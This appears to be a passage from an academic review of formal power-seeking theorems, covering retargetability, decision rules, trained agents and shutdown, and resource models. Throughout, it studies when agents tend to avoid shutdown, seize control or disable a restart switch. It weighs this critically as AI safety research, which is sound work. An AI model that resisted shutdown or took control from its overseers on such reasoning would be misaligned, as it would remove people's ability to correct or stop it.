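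### Which goals are admissible

The result about leaving the room assumes that any screen can have any reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a typical such reward function would look like random noise to a person, and that people often specify rewards more compactly. They therefore repeat the analysis with a reward that depends on only four values: those of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet. The permutations now rearrange these values instead of the rewards of individual screens.

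An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with the value of each of these three items gives a factor of 3. A maximiser still tends to leave, but changing only the set of admissible goals has reduced the guaranteed factor from the ratio between two huge collections of screens to 3.

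A narrow enough set of goals can remove the tendency. Suppose Θ contains only the two Pac-Man goals that give death a utility of 10. Both goals favour death, and the swaps that would make them favour survival produce goals outside Θ. If Θ instead contains only goals that rank death last, every goal in Θ favours survival, so the counting argument is unnecessary.

Sometimes a permuted goal is admissible but identical to the original, as when a goal assigns zero to everything. If a procedure favours A under that goal, the procedure cannot be retargetable on any Θ that includes the goal, even if the swaps work for every other goal. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that receives no reward signal and stays in the first room by default, and they exclude the all-zero reward when they discuss learning algorithms. The exception is a problem for a theorem about every orbit, but it does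 not change the counts in the other orbits.

Within Θ, every member of an orbit counts equally, as in the 2021 theorem. Thorstad criticizes that theorem, but he expects many of his criticisms to apply to later theorems that extend it.

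## Which decision rules are covered and which escape

A poor optimiser can still be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove (Proposition A.11) that the tendency towards larger sets of options holds for agents that maximise, minimise, settle for a good enough option, or choose partly at random. In each case, if the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, the tendency holds with factor *n*.

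### The rules on three outcomes

Pac-Man's six goals, which assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, a cherry and an apple, are enough to compare the rules. Each rule turns a goal into a choice differently:

- A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility.
- A minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility.
- A Boltzmann chooser may pick any outcome, but its odds of picking one rise exponentially with utility.
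- A best-of-*k* chooser draws *k* outcomes at random, possibly with repeats, and takes the best of them.
- A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold.
- A quantilizer ranks the outcomes by utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution. The proposition requires a uniform base, which gives every outcome the same weight.

If an option is a gamble, all these rules use its expected utility. The proposition has seven items because maximising appears twice, with two ways of handling ties.

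Minimising a utility function is the same as maximising it with the signs reversed, so a minimiser shows the same pattern as a maximiser. The minimiser chooses death only when death has a utility of 0, which is true of two of the six goals.

A Boltzmann chooser has a temperature, *T*, that controls how random it is. Its probability of choosing death is

P(death) = e^(*u*(death)/*T*) / [e^(*u*(death)/*T*) + e^(*u*(cherry)/*T*) + e^(*u*(apple)/*T*)]

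At a temperature of 1, the utilities 10, 5 and 0 have weights of about 22,026, 148 and 1. The agent therefore dies with a probability of at least .993 under two of the goals and survives with a probability of at least .993 under the other four.

A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5 and picks between them at random. It always survives under the two goals that make death worth 0, and has an even chance of dying under the other four. Survival is therefore strictly more likely under two goals and death under none, which meets the definition of a factor of 2 because 2 is at least twice 0. However, Turner and Tadepalli claim in the caption to their table of examples that two-thirds of the goals strictly favour survival under each rule shown. For this satisficer, only one-third do.

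The table below counts the goals for these rules and a few others.

| Rule | Survival more likely | Tie | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of two draws | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, top third | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quantilizer, top two-thirds | 2 | 4 | 0 |
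| Random choice of outcome | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When the Boltzmann chooser's temperature rises above about 10.4, it becomes more likely to choose a fruit than death for all six goals, up from four. At a temperature of 20, even when death is worth 10, it has only a 42% chance of choosing death and a 58% chance of choosing one of the two fruits.

### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Most of these cases follow from a more general result, Theorem A.13. It applies to any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the number of options and their expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli call such rules EU-determined. For example, if one option is worth 10 and two others are worth less, an EU-determined rule chooses the first with the same probability whether or not that option is death.

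Let *A* and *B* be two sets of lotteries from the agent's menu. If *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, and the relabellings that produce them leave the whole menu unchanged, then every EU-determined rule favours *B* over *A* with factor *n*. The counting argument for retargetable procedures applies because relabelling the options and their utilities together does not change the list of expected utilities.

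The theorem covers some strange agents, such as one that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to 7. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, this agent always takes the outcome worth 5, so it dies under two goals and survives under four. The theorem also covers agents that combine rules. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or satisfice is still EU-determined.

Such different rules agree because of the symmetry requirement. Without it, they can favour different choices. When survival offers Pac-Man only gambles between the two fruits, a maximiser with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 chooses death under four of the six goals. A minimiser with the same options chooses survival under four, because it favours a gamble that might yield the outcome worth 0. The theorem therefore shows only that the decision rule cannot reverse the majority when the options are symmetric in the required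 way.

### Why minimisers and random choosers are covered

The theorem's coverage of minimisers and random choosers can be read as a strength. A designer who worries that a maximiser would seek power might build a satisficer instead, hoping it would stop once it had enough. The theorem implies that, with symmetric options, this change alone will not make death the more common choice. The argument also doesn't assume that advanced systems will be perfectly rational, which critics of the 2021 theorem could reasonably doubt.

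The same fact also supports a more deflationary reading, that the number of outcomes fixes the average probability of choosing death for any EU-determined rule that always picks one of the available outcomes. Pac-Man has three outcomes, and each has each utility equally often across the six goals. Such a rule therefore picks each outcome equally often, so its average probability of choosing death is exactly 1/3. A maximiser dies for certain under two of the six goals, and a random chooser dies a third of the time under all six. If the game had three different death screens and two fruits, the average would be 3/5 for both choosers.

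The random chooser has the highest count in the table even though it doesn't want anything, so the factor of 2 does not measure how much an agent wants to survive.

The difference between these agents becomes clear if escaping the ghost lowers Pac-Man's utility, say by 3 units. A maximiser that values the cherry at 10 and death at 5 still escapes, because 10 − 3 = 7 is more than 5. If escaping lowers utility by 12 instead, the maximiser chooses death under any of the six goals. A random chooser escapes two-thirds of the time in both cases. A minimiser is more willing to escape when the reduction is larger, because it prefers lower utility.

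Debates about AI risk mostly concern agents that would overcome obstacles and make sacrifices to keep their options open. Theorem A.13 puts these agents in the same class as agents that would not. It is strong evidence that the count of goals does not depend on optimality, but weak evidence about how hard a given agent would work to keep operating.

### Quantilizers with a non-uniform base

Jessica Taylor, whose definition Turner and Tadepalli adapt, proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers. The safety is supposed to come from the base distribution. If the base consists of plans that people might carry out, a quantilizer picks from the better ones and rarely does anything a person would never do. A uniform base loses this advantage because it gives a bizarre plan the same weight as an ordinary one.

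A quantilizer with a non-uniform base is not EU-determined, because two plans with the same expected utility can have different probabilities. The tendency may persist or reverse, depending on the base. Suppose the base gives death a weight of 80% and each fruit 10%, and the quantilizer picks from the top half. It chooses death with probability 100% if death is worth 10, 80% if death is worth 5, and 60% if death is worth 0, so death is more likely than survival under all six goals. If the base instead gives death 40% and each fruit 30%, survival is more likely under four of the six goals, which is the usual split, although Proposition A.11 does not cover this case.

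A non-uniform base also gives a guarantee that holds for every goal. A quantilizer never picks a plan more than 1/*q* times as often as the base does. If the base has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a plan that involves seizing power, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth (*q* = 0.1) has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one.

That guarantee applies to a single draw, but people may draw more than once. If 99% of draws do nothing useful, and the user discards those and tries again, up to a tenth of the remaining plans could involve seizing power. The base therefore has to be safe among the plans people would want to use, as well as on average.

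### Preferences about one's own acts

An agent may care about what it does as well as what happens as a result. Someone may refuse to rob a bank because they object to being a robber, even if they would put the money to good use. Similarly, an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power could turn down a power-seeking option even if it led to much better outcomes. Its choice then depends on more than the expected utilities of the outcomes, so Theorem A.13 doesn't apply to the original menu.

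Tarsney thinks such preferences would rule out any claim that a random agent is certain to pursue a given means. He is less convinced that they undermine the weaker claim that most agents would pursue it. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it, so the two might cancel out. He leaves a full treatment to another paper.

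In the Pac-Man example, suppose fleeing the ghost has a value of its own, equally likely to be positive or negative. The positive and negative values cancel only if they are small enough. If the value is 7, a maximiser flees under all six goals, and if it is −7, under two. That is 8 out of 12, or two-thirds, the same share as before. A value of 20 or −20 outweighs any difference in value between the outcomes, so a maximiser flees under all six goals or under none, and the share falls to half.

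A majority therefore still favors survival as long as outcomes sometimes decide the choice, but that majority shrinks as preferences about acts become more dominant. The calculation also assumes that aversion and attraction are equally likely. A developer who deliberately trains a system to dislike taking control is trying to change those odds.

If an agent cares only about its acts, the tendency can disappear. Imagine a robot that sends three commands to its motors, each "left" or "right". If the first command is "left", it permanently disconnects the motors, and later commands have no effect. If the robot cares about the route it travels, disconnecting leaves it one possible route and staying connected leaves it four. Staying connected is then best under four-fifths of the ways to assign five different values to the routes.

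But if the robot cares only about the sequence of commands, its options are evenly split, with four sequences beginning with "left" and four with "right". Each goal that favours staying connected has a partner that favours disconnecting, so equally many goals favour each. This is true even though the robot is still a maximiser and Theorem A.13 still applies.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. Someone might have no preference between a career in law and a career in music, and still have none after the law firm offers slightly more money. If they had considered the two careers equally good, the extra money would have made them prefer law. A single utility function cannot describe incomplete preferences, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are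 either equal or one is larger.

Theorem A.13 does not cover agents of this kind because it requires expected utilities, which they lack. Whether the tendency disappears depends on what the agent does when its preferences don't determine a choice. Suppose Pac-Man prefers one of the three outcomes to a second, and has no preference between the third and either of them. In two of the six possible sets of such preferences, he prefers a fruit to death. In the other four, he prefers neither fruit to death.

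If Pac-Man rules out any outcome when he prefers another to it, then picks at random among the rest, he always survives in the first two cases and has an even chance of dying in the other four. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 has the same counts. The procedure is still retargetable, so the general theorem on retargetability covers it.

If death is the default and Pac-Man leaves it only for something he prefers, he dies in four cases and survives in two, so the tendency reverses. Retargetability fails here because permuting the preferences does not change which outcome is the default. Incomplete preferences could therefore help a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown, but only if combined with a rule that makes shutdown the default.

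### Goals that favour shutdown

A designer could also keep the same decision rule and give the agent a final goal of being shut down. We then can't predict this agent's behavior from how agents would behave under most possible goals, because the permuted versions of its goal are no longer admissible.

An agent's decision rule determines how reliably it chooses death when death is worth the most. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a maximiser dies and a Boltzmann chooser at a temperature of 1 almost certainly does. A minimiser picks the apple. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 survives half the time because the cherry is also good enough. Accepting any good-enough outcome makes the satisficer less reliable here, though the same trait might make it seem safer.

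An agent that wants to be off in the long run may still have an incentive to take control away from people before it shuts down. Suppose a robot expects its engineers to restart it 40% of the time if it shuts down now. Disabling the restart switch first would raise its chance of staying off from 60% to 90%, so a maximiser with this goal would disable it.

### Very short horizons

Options that become available later are worth little to an agent that barely values the future. Suppose an agent can switch itself off permanently, or step into a hallway and then settle in any of three rooms. The rewards of all five states are independent draws, uniform between 0 and 1. In terms of average reward per step, staying on is better if

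(1 − γ) × (reward of the hallway) + γ × (reward of the best room) > (reward of being off)

The reward of being off is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that this holds equals the average of the left-hand side. The hallway's reward averages 1/2, and the best of three rooms averages 3/4:

P(staying on is best) = (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

For an agent with γ close to 1, staying on is best about three-quarters of the time. With a γ of 0.1, it is best 52.5% of the time. At 0, the agent compares only the hallway with being off, and the two are equally likely to be better. The tendency to favor staying on is therefore weak for small positive values of γ and disappears only at 0.

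An agent that looks only at its next move can even tend towards death, as in the *Montezuma's Revenge* example, but only if it assigns values to the moves themselves. The hallway agent assigns values to states, and a short horizon produces a tie.

### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

Some writers argue that sufficiently capable agents will not escape in most of these ways, because they will end up as expected-utility maximisers. Agents with inconsistent preferences, like Omohundro's circling traveller, can end up worse off by their own standards. If training or another optimisation process penalises such losses, it should eventually remove the preferences that cause them.

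Tarsney cites Eliezer Yudkowsky for this argument but is sceptical of it, and he refers readers to critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Tarsney's own results still assume that agents maximise expected utility.

The argument that avoiding sure losses turns an agent into a maximiser can fail when the agent's preferences are incomplete. Suppose an agent prefers a large cherry to a small one, but has no preference between an apple and either cherry. It might swap the large cherry for the apple and then the apple for the small cherry, ending up worse off. But it can avoid this loss without filling the gaps in its preferences, by remembering what it has given up and refusing to swap for anything worse.

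Another difficulty is that almost any behaviour counts as maximising something. AI Impacts' essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they began with less money, but the money wasn't wasted if they wanted to visit Paris. An agent that cares about whole histories could have a similar reason for any sequence of actions, including twitching at random. The essay sets out this objection in detail, but its title states that coherence arguments do push agents towards goal-directed behaviour.

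The dispute about maximising matters less because Theorem A.13 also covers satisficers and Boltzmann choosers, which remain possible if the argument from sure losses fails. Even if that argument succeeds, it shows only that an agent maximises some utility function. That function could be defined over sequences of motor commands, in which case the agent has no general tendency to keep its options open.

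A comment on the forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* proposes classifying agents by whether they care about what will happen in the future, rather than by whether they are VNM agents, which meet John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected-utility maximisation. If an agent does care about the future, instrumental convergence follows unless other concerns override it. This fits the cases above fairly well, with two qualifications. A random chooser tends towards the larger set without caring about anything, and an agent that wants to be shut down cares about the future but has no general reason to stay on.

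## Whether the result reaches agents produced by training

Every decision rule discussed so far takes a goal as an input. For example, a maximiser or a satisficer receives Pac-Man's utilities and returns a choice. Developers who train an agent can't set its goal this way. They write a reward function and run a training process that produces a policy. If the policy pursues a goal, that goal results from training and may differ from the reward function.

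Turner and Tadepalli extend their theorem to training by treating the whole process as one decision procedure, with the reward function as its parameter θ. Training on the same θ can produce different policies because the starting weights and the exploration are partly random. Averaging over this randomness gives the probability that training on θ leads to each kind of behaviour. If permuting the rewards shifts these probabilities in the way retargetability requires, the theorem applies regardless of how the training algorithm works internally.

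The theorem then counts reward functions that developers could have used, each in a separate training run. It doesn't describe how a finished agent would behave if someone changed its goal.

### A learner that tries five moves

Turner and Tadepalli's simplest training process is a bandit learner, which repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards are unknown at first. The actions are the five opening moves in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each has a fixed reward, so trying a move once reveals its reward exactly. The learner keeps an estimate of each move's reward. On most trials it makes the move with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four at random. After *T* trials, it settles on the move with the highest estimate.

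The learner can miss the best move only if it never tries it, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^*T*. Turner and Tadepalli use this bound to prove that the learner is 4-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four moves. If training ends with "down", "down" had the highest reward. Swapping its reward with that of any other move makes that other move best, and the learner will almost certainly find it.

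How likely the learner is to find the best move depends on how much it explores. The proof sets *T* at 100 but doesn't fix ε. If ε is 0.1, the chance of missing the best move is at most 0.975^100, or about 8%. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 78%, which is too weak for the proof. Suppose a learner never explores and starts with an estimate of 1 for "down" and 0 for every other move. If all the true rewards are positive, it tries "down", gets a positive reward and never tries another move, however the rewards are arranged.

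So the theorem can cover a learning process, given enough exploration. But this learner chooses between moves, and where "down" is the only safe move, the larger set consists of the four moves that kill the agent.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli prove that an exact maximiser tends to leave the game's first room, but whether training produces agents that leave is a more interesting question. Their proof assumes that far more final screens require leaving than don't. They argue for this assumption semi-formally and don't count the screens.

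Nobody could run this maximiser, because it would have to search about 10^699 sequences of moves (1,000 steps with five possible moves at each). A learning algorithm has to find good outcomes by exploring, and outcomes it never finds can't affect what it learns.

DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm published in 2015, shows what happens when exploration fails. It trains a neural network to estimate the value of each move from what is on the screen. In published tests it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. A player needs that key to leave the first room, and the swords, torches and amulets are all in other rooms. Suppose the reward depended only on which items the agent holds at the end. Whatever the items were worth, DQN would receive zero reward throughout training and learn the same policy, which stays in the first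 room. Changing the items' values would therefore have no more effect on DQN than on a rule that ignores its goal. Turner and Tadepalli didn't test this by training DQN on permuted rewards, but the inference is strong if the agent never reached the key.

They then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. Every item has a different positive value. A sword is now within reach, so if the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. If the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, swapping their values makes the agent leave to get the sword. One such swap is enough for simple retargetability, so staying can't be the more common result in any orbit.

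But according to Turner and Tadepalli, the agent can also leave and finish with both a sword and a key. Item values add up, so this inventory is worth 7 both before and after the swap, more than either item alone. An agent that finds this combination will leave whatever positive values the items have. The condition for retargetability then holds trivially, because no goal under consideration favours staying. The swap matters only for a learner that sometimes misses the combination. The argument is also semi-formal, since it describes a hypothetical algorithm and assumes it reliably gets the best inventory within its reach.

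For the whole level, Turner and Tadepalli consider Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has reached and explores further from there. They think it would probably explore well even if only items gave rewards, so they think it is more retargetable than DQN. They report no experiment with permuted rewards.

### Are better algorithms more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore reflects a general pattern. A good learning algorithm can train agents for many tasks, so changing the reward should change what the agent achieves. Suppose the game's initial state has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the reward moves to the end of the game, only a strong algorithm learns to get there, which makes it retargetable from staying put to finishing the game.

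They apply the same reasoning to the real world. In 2022 they wrote that training an agent was not yet dangerous because no agent could learn the complex actions needed to stay switched on against its designers' wishes. On this view, those agents were safe because they were incompetent, and better training would remove that protection.

The examples support the narrower claim that training can't direct an agent towards outcomes it never discovers. The general claim is much less certain. An agent that picks a final screen at random and goes there passes the test for retargetability, although its choice of screen takes no skill. A chess program can be extremely strong and still be unable to reach any outcome beyond the board. A developer might prefer a training process that can't produce certain behaviours under any reward function, and such a process could be better because it is less retargetable.

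Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under mild conditions, an algorithm that approaches optimal behaviour over time would show the same tendencies as an optimal agent after some finite number of steps. One such algorithm is value iteration, which repeatedly updates its estimates of how good each state is and eventually finds an optimal policy. The claim is easy to see for a single orbit without ties, since the orbit has finitely many members and the algorithm makes the right choice for each of them after enough steps. It is harder to find one number of steps that works for every orbit, because two outcomes can have rewards that are arbitrarily close together. The conjecture would also not cover modern neural networks whose training has not been shown to approach an optimal policy.

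### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, separate the reward function used in training from the goal that the agent learns. They assume that the agent learns some goal, which they also represent as a reward function. The candidates for this goal form the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal.

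CoinRun, a platform game, illustrates why this set can contain very different goals. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level. An agent that runs to the end could have the goal of reaching the coin or of reaching the end, and it would behave the same way in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown leads to a final state that the agent visits once. The agent has never been in any of the states it can reach from the new situation, including the shutdown state. No state has a negative reward.

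The proof compares the shutdown state with a recurrent state, meaning one that the agent can return to again and again with certainty. Let *V* be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, discounted so that a visit at step *t* counts as γ^(*t* − 1). If the agent can get there in one step and stay, then

*V* = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar warehouse can shut down or move to a charging bay and stay there. With a γ of 0.9, *V* is 10. The table shows the value of each choice before and after the two states swap rewards.

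| Rewards | Shut down | Stay in the charging bay |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown 8, bay 0.5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 |
| Shutdown 0.5, bay 8 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 8 × 10 = 72 |

The robot never visited either state in training, so the swap changes none of the rewards it received during training. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible. The training data therefore fit both a goal that favours shutdown and one that favours staying on.

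The swap works whenever *V* is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least *V* times the bay's, so shutdown's reward is larger unless both are zero. After the swap, the bay gives the larger reward more than once, while shutdown gives the smaller one only once.

Whether *V* is greater than 1 depends on the discount factor. Suppose the new situation contains three rooms where the agent can stay forever, which it can first reach at steps 1, 10 and 100. For a room first reached at step *k*, *V* is γ^(*k* − 1)/(1 − γ).

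| First visit | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | Any γ above 0 |
| Step 10 | γ above about 0.825 |
| Step 100 | γ above about 0.966 |

Each qualifying room provides one swap. No two swaps produce the same goal, because each moves shutdown's old reward, which was higher than any qualifying room's, to a different room. With *n* qualifying rooms, the retargetability theorem gives a factor of *n*, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals. In the example, this fraction is 2/3 if γ is 0.9 and 3/4 if γ is 0.97. As γ approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state qualifies.

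### How much depends on the reward for shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for future work on how likely these are to hold. The result depends heavily on the assumption that no reward is negative, even though that assumption looks harmless.

Suppose the rewards for shutdown and the charging bay are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. Shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times the bay's, which happens 5% of the time. The robot therefore stays on for 95% of goals, although it has only one place to go. If both rewards are instead uniform between −1 and 0, shutdown is optimal 95% of the time, because staying on means receiving a penalty repeatedly.

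Training may not be able to distinguish these cases. If every training episode has the same length, subtracting 1 from all rewards lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the same actions remain optimal. For each goal with positive rewards, there is then one with negative rewards that is also consistent with training. Excluding the negative goals is therefore a substantive assumption about what agents learn.

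The result also depends on how shutdown is modeled. In the 2021 theorem, an agent that shuts down stays in the shutdown state and receives that state's reward at every later step. Under that rule, the robot with one charging bay would choose shutdown half the time. Most of the difference between 50% and 95% comes from counting shutdown's reward once and the bay's reward repeatedly. The 2021 model fits better if an agent cares about having been shut down in the same continuing way that it cares about staying in the bay.

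### Whether the swap really preserves training behaviour

Krakovna and Kramar argue that changing the rewards of unvisited states leaves a goal training-compatible because the agent never received those rewards. But their definition also requires that each action taken in training was better than the alternatives, and an alternative might have led to an unvisited state.

Suppose an agent always turned left at a fork during training, for a reward of 5. Turning right would have led to a room it has never seen. A training-compatible goal can't give that room so much reward that turning right would have been better. If a swap gives the room a reward of 100, turning left is no longer optimal, so the new goal is not training-compatible.

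The proof rules out paths from the new situation back to the training states. To make the swap safe, it should also rule out paths from the training states to the states whose rewards are swapped. This added condition is natural in CoinRun if the game picks the level and the agent can't move between levels. It is less natural for an agent that could have reached the new situation during training.

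The shutdown state must be new too. If developers shut the agent down during training, that state's reward affects which goals are compatible with the training data, and swapping it with another state's reward can make a compatible goal incompatible. The theorem then gives no guarantee. An agent trained to accept shutdown may still not accept it in new situations, but this proof doesn't show that.

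### Which goals training selects

The two most important assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcomes. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, comes close to this by design. It learns one model to predict the results of its actions and another to predict reward, and uses both to compare possible plans. In other systems, a single network would have to develop something equivalent on its own. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which networks showed signs of planning, including one where an agent in a car-racing game learned to predict the results of its actions without being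 explicitly trained to. They consider it an open question how much existing systems plan in this way, but expect such planning to become much more common because it uses limited data efficiently.

A policy can also learn several interacting goals, which a single learned reward function can represent only if they combine into one consistent score. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues its goal optimally in a situation it has never encountered, which requires it to know what the shutdown action does and where it could go instead. So Krakovna and Kramar drop the assumption that the agent maximises the training reward, but still assume that it maximises some reward function.

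The random draw is harder to defend. The set of compatible goals has no uniform distribution, because multiplying all the rewards in a goal by any positive number gives another compatible goal. The counting argument needs only the weaker assumption that goals in the same orbit are equally likely. But even under that assumption, the rewards of unfamiliar states are unrelated to what the agent learned in training.

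In practice, what networks learn seems to carry over to new situations in a more orderly way. The CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level in new levels, where a random member of the compatible set could just as well have valued some arbitrary platform. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar case in which InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. They expect training to favour simple goals and goals that consistently correlate with reward.

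These preferences could make avoiding shutdown either more or less common than the theorem suggests. Many tasks require resources, so training might reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself. But a general goal of following instructions might include obeying an instruction to shut down. Suppose an orbit has one goal that favours shutdown and three that favour staying on. If training is ten times as likely to produce the shutdown goal as each of the others, the chance of staying on falls from 3/4 to 3/13, or about 23%.

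*What power seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines Krakovna and Kramar's result among other theorems. Thorstad objects that we learn little about an agent from permuted versions of its goals. This objection is weaker here than against the 2021 theorem, because every permuted goal must at least fit the agent's training. It still applies to everything that training leaves open, which is where the swap takes place.

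### Reward as a cause of learning

Turner had already questioned the link between reward functions and goals in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that a reward function is not best understood as a utility function, because it changes the network rather than giving it a measure of how good an outcome is.

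The mechanics of policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights directly to make rewarded actions more likely, show why. In the simplest version, after the network takes action *a* in state *s*, the algorithm updates the weights *w* as follows:

new *w* = *w* + α × reward × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network takes this action, ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The reward only scales the update. The network doesn't need to represent the reward, and many internal processes could produce the rewarded action.

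Turner's example is a robot rewarded for picking up trash. He thinks it is usually more accurate to say that the reward strengthens whatever inside the network recognises trash, looks for it and puts it away than to treat the reward as a measure of how good it is to have the trash put away. Those habits may or may not amount to a goal of having a clean room.

This weakens the step from "most reward functions" to "most trained agents". Permuting a reward function permutes the agent's goal only if training makes the agent pursue that function. The DQN example is an extreme case where this fails, because rewards the agent never encounters have no effect on it. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the problem in a footnote, warning that they use "reward function" loosely to describe a trained agent's goals.

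Turner later clarified that his essay was about policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment. In an agent like PlaNet, which plans with a learned model of reward, the goals are much more closely connected to the reward function. Some of his readers think that highly capable agents will work this way. The objection is also weaker against Krakovna and Kramar's theorem than against the earlier ones, because theirs allows the learned goal to differ from the training reward. Their theorem could still fail to apply if an agent's habits don't amount to pursuing any goal.

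### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and first author of the paper on deep learning, had criticised the use of optimal policies in an online discussion with Turner. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on where training starts. In his view, a highly intelligent planner without any goals would probably develop them if trained on a random reward function, but a network with random weights would more likely get stuck at mediocre behaviour and never form anything like a goal.

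Ngo also argued that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. A human with the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproducing would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we would learn little from this about how actual people behave. In a realistic environment, the optimal policy would be impossibly complicated. He compared an optimal policy stored as a table of states and actions to "a cheat sheet", which differs from skill even though the two can look alike in very simple cases.

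Turner defended the theory as a simplified first step. He argued that people can already see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, so a superintelligent agent could see it too. He compared this to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, whose opening move he couldn't predict, though he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. This is a good reason to expect that an intelligent agent would notice the benefits of staying on, but it assumes that the agent has a goal that staying on would serve.

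Ngo's last objection was to that assumption. Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training to pursue the goals it learned, and the goals that networks tend to learn may look very different from the set of possible reward functions. He gave a hypothetical case in which networks easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan for outcomes. Training on almost any reward function would then produce agents that do well without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important but still thought the idealised theory was useful.

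He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen had made his own work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting as results about utility functions inside an agent, defined over the concepts the agent uses to plan, but not very informative about optimal policies for a reward function. On this reading, researchers would first have to show that a trained agent contains such a utility function, and then work out which ones training tends to produce. Krakovna and Kramar assume an answer to both questions.

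In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner writes that he sees no good evidence or argument that future language models will become an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He does worry about people building agents out of these models and instructing them to carry out large projects. Such an agent takes a goal as an input, much like the decision rules in the retargetability theorem. The relevant count would then cover the instructions that people might give it, which are far from a random sample of possible goals.

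## What the environment must be like: resources and other agents

The theorems so far assume an environment in which one choice leaves more options open than another. Pac-Man, for example, would tend to die if the game had more possible deaths than fruits. How widely agents tend to seek power therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent, especially on whether taking resources benefits the agent and how other agents respond.

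### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent takes one action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy or matter, but also a technology, since having it makes new actions possible.

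The agent's utility is a sum over the regions' final states:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region ends up in. Since the regions affect each other only through the shared pool, anything the agent does in such a region is only a means to its goals in other regions.

Extra resources never hurt the agent in this model, because it can leave them unused. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses at every step and at some point yields new ones. Suppose a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and a best plan ignores the region but leaves enough resources idle for it. Adding the cheap lunch changes nothing the agent cares about, so the extended plan is also a best plan (Theorem 1). This result is weak, since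 the agent would do equally well by leaving the region alone.

Theorem 2 adds the condition that the new resources allow a better plan for the other regions than any the agent could carry out there without them. Every best plan then extracts something from the region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

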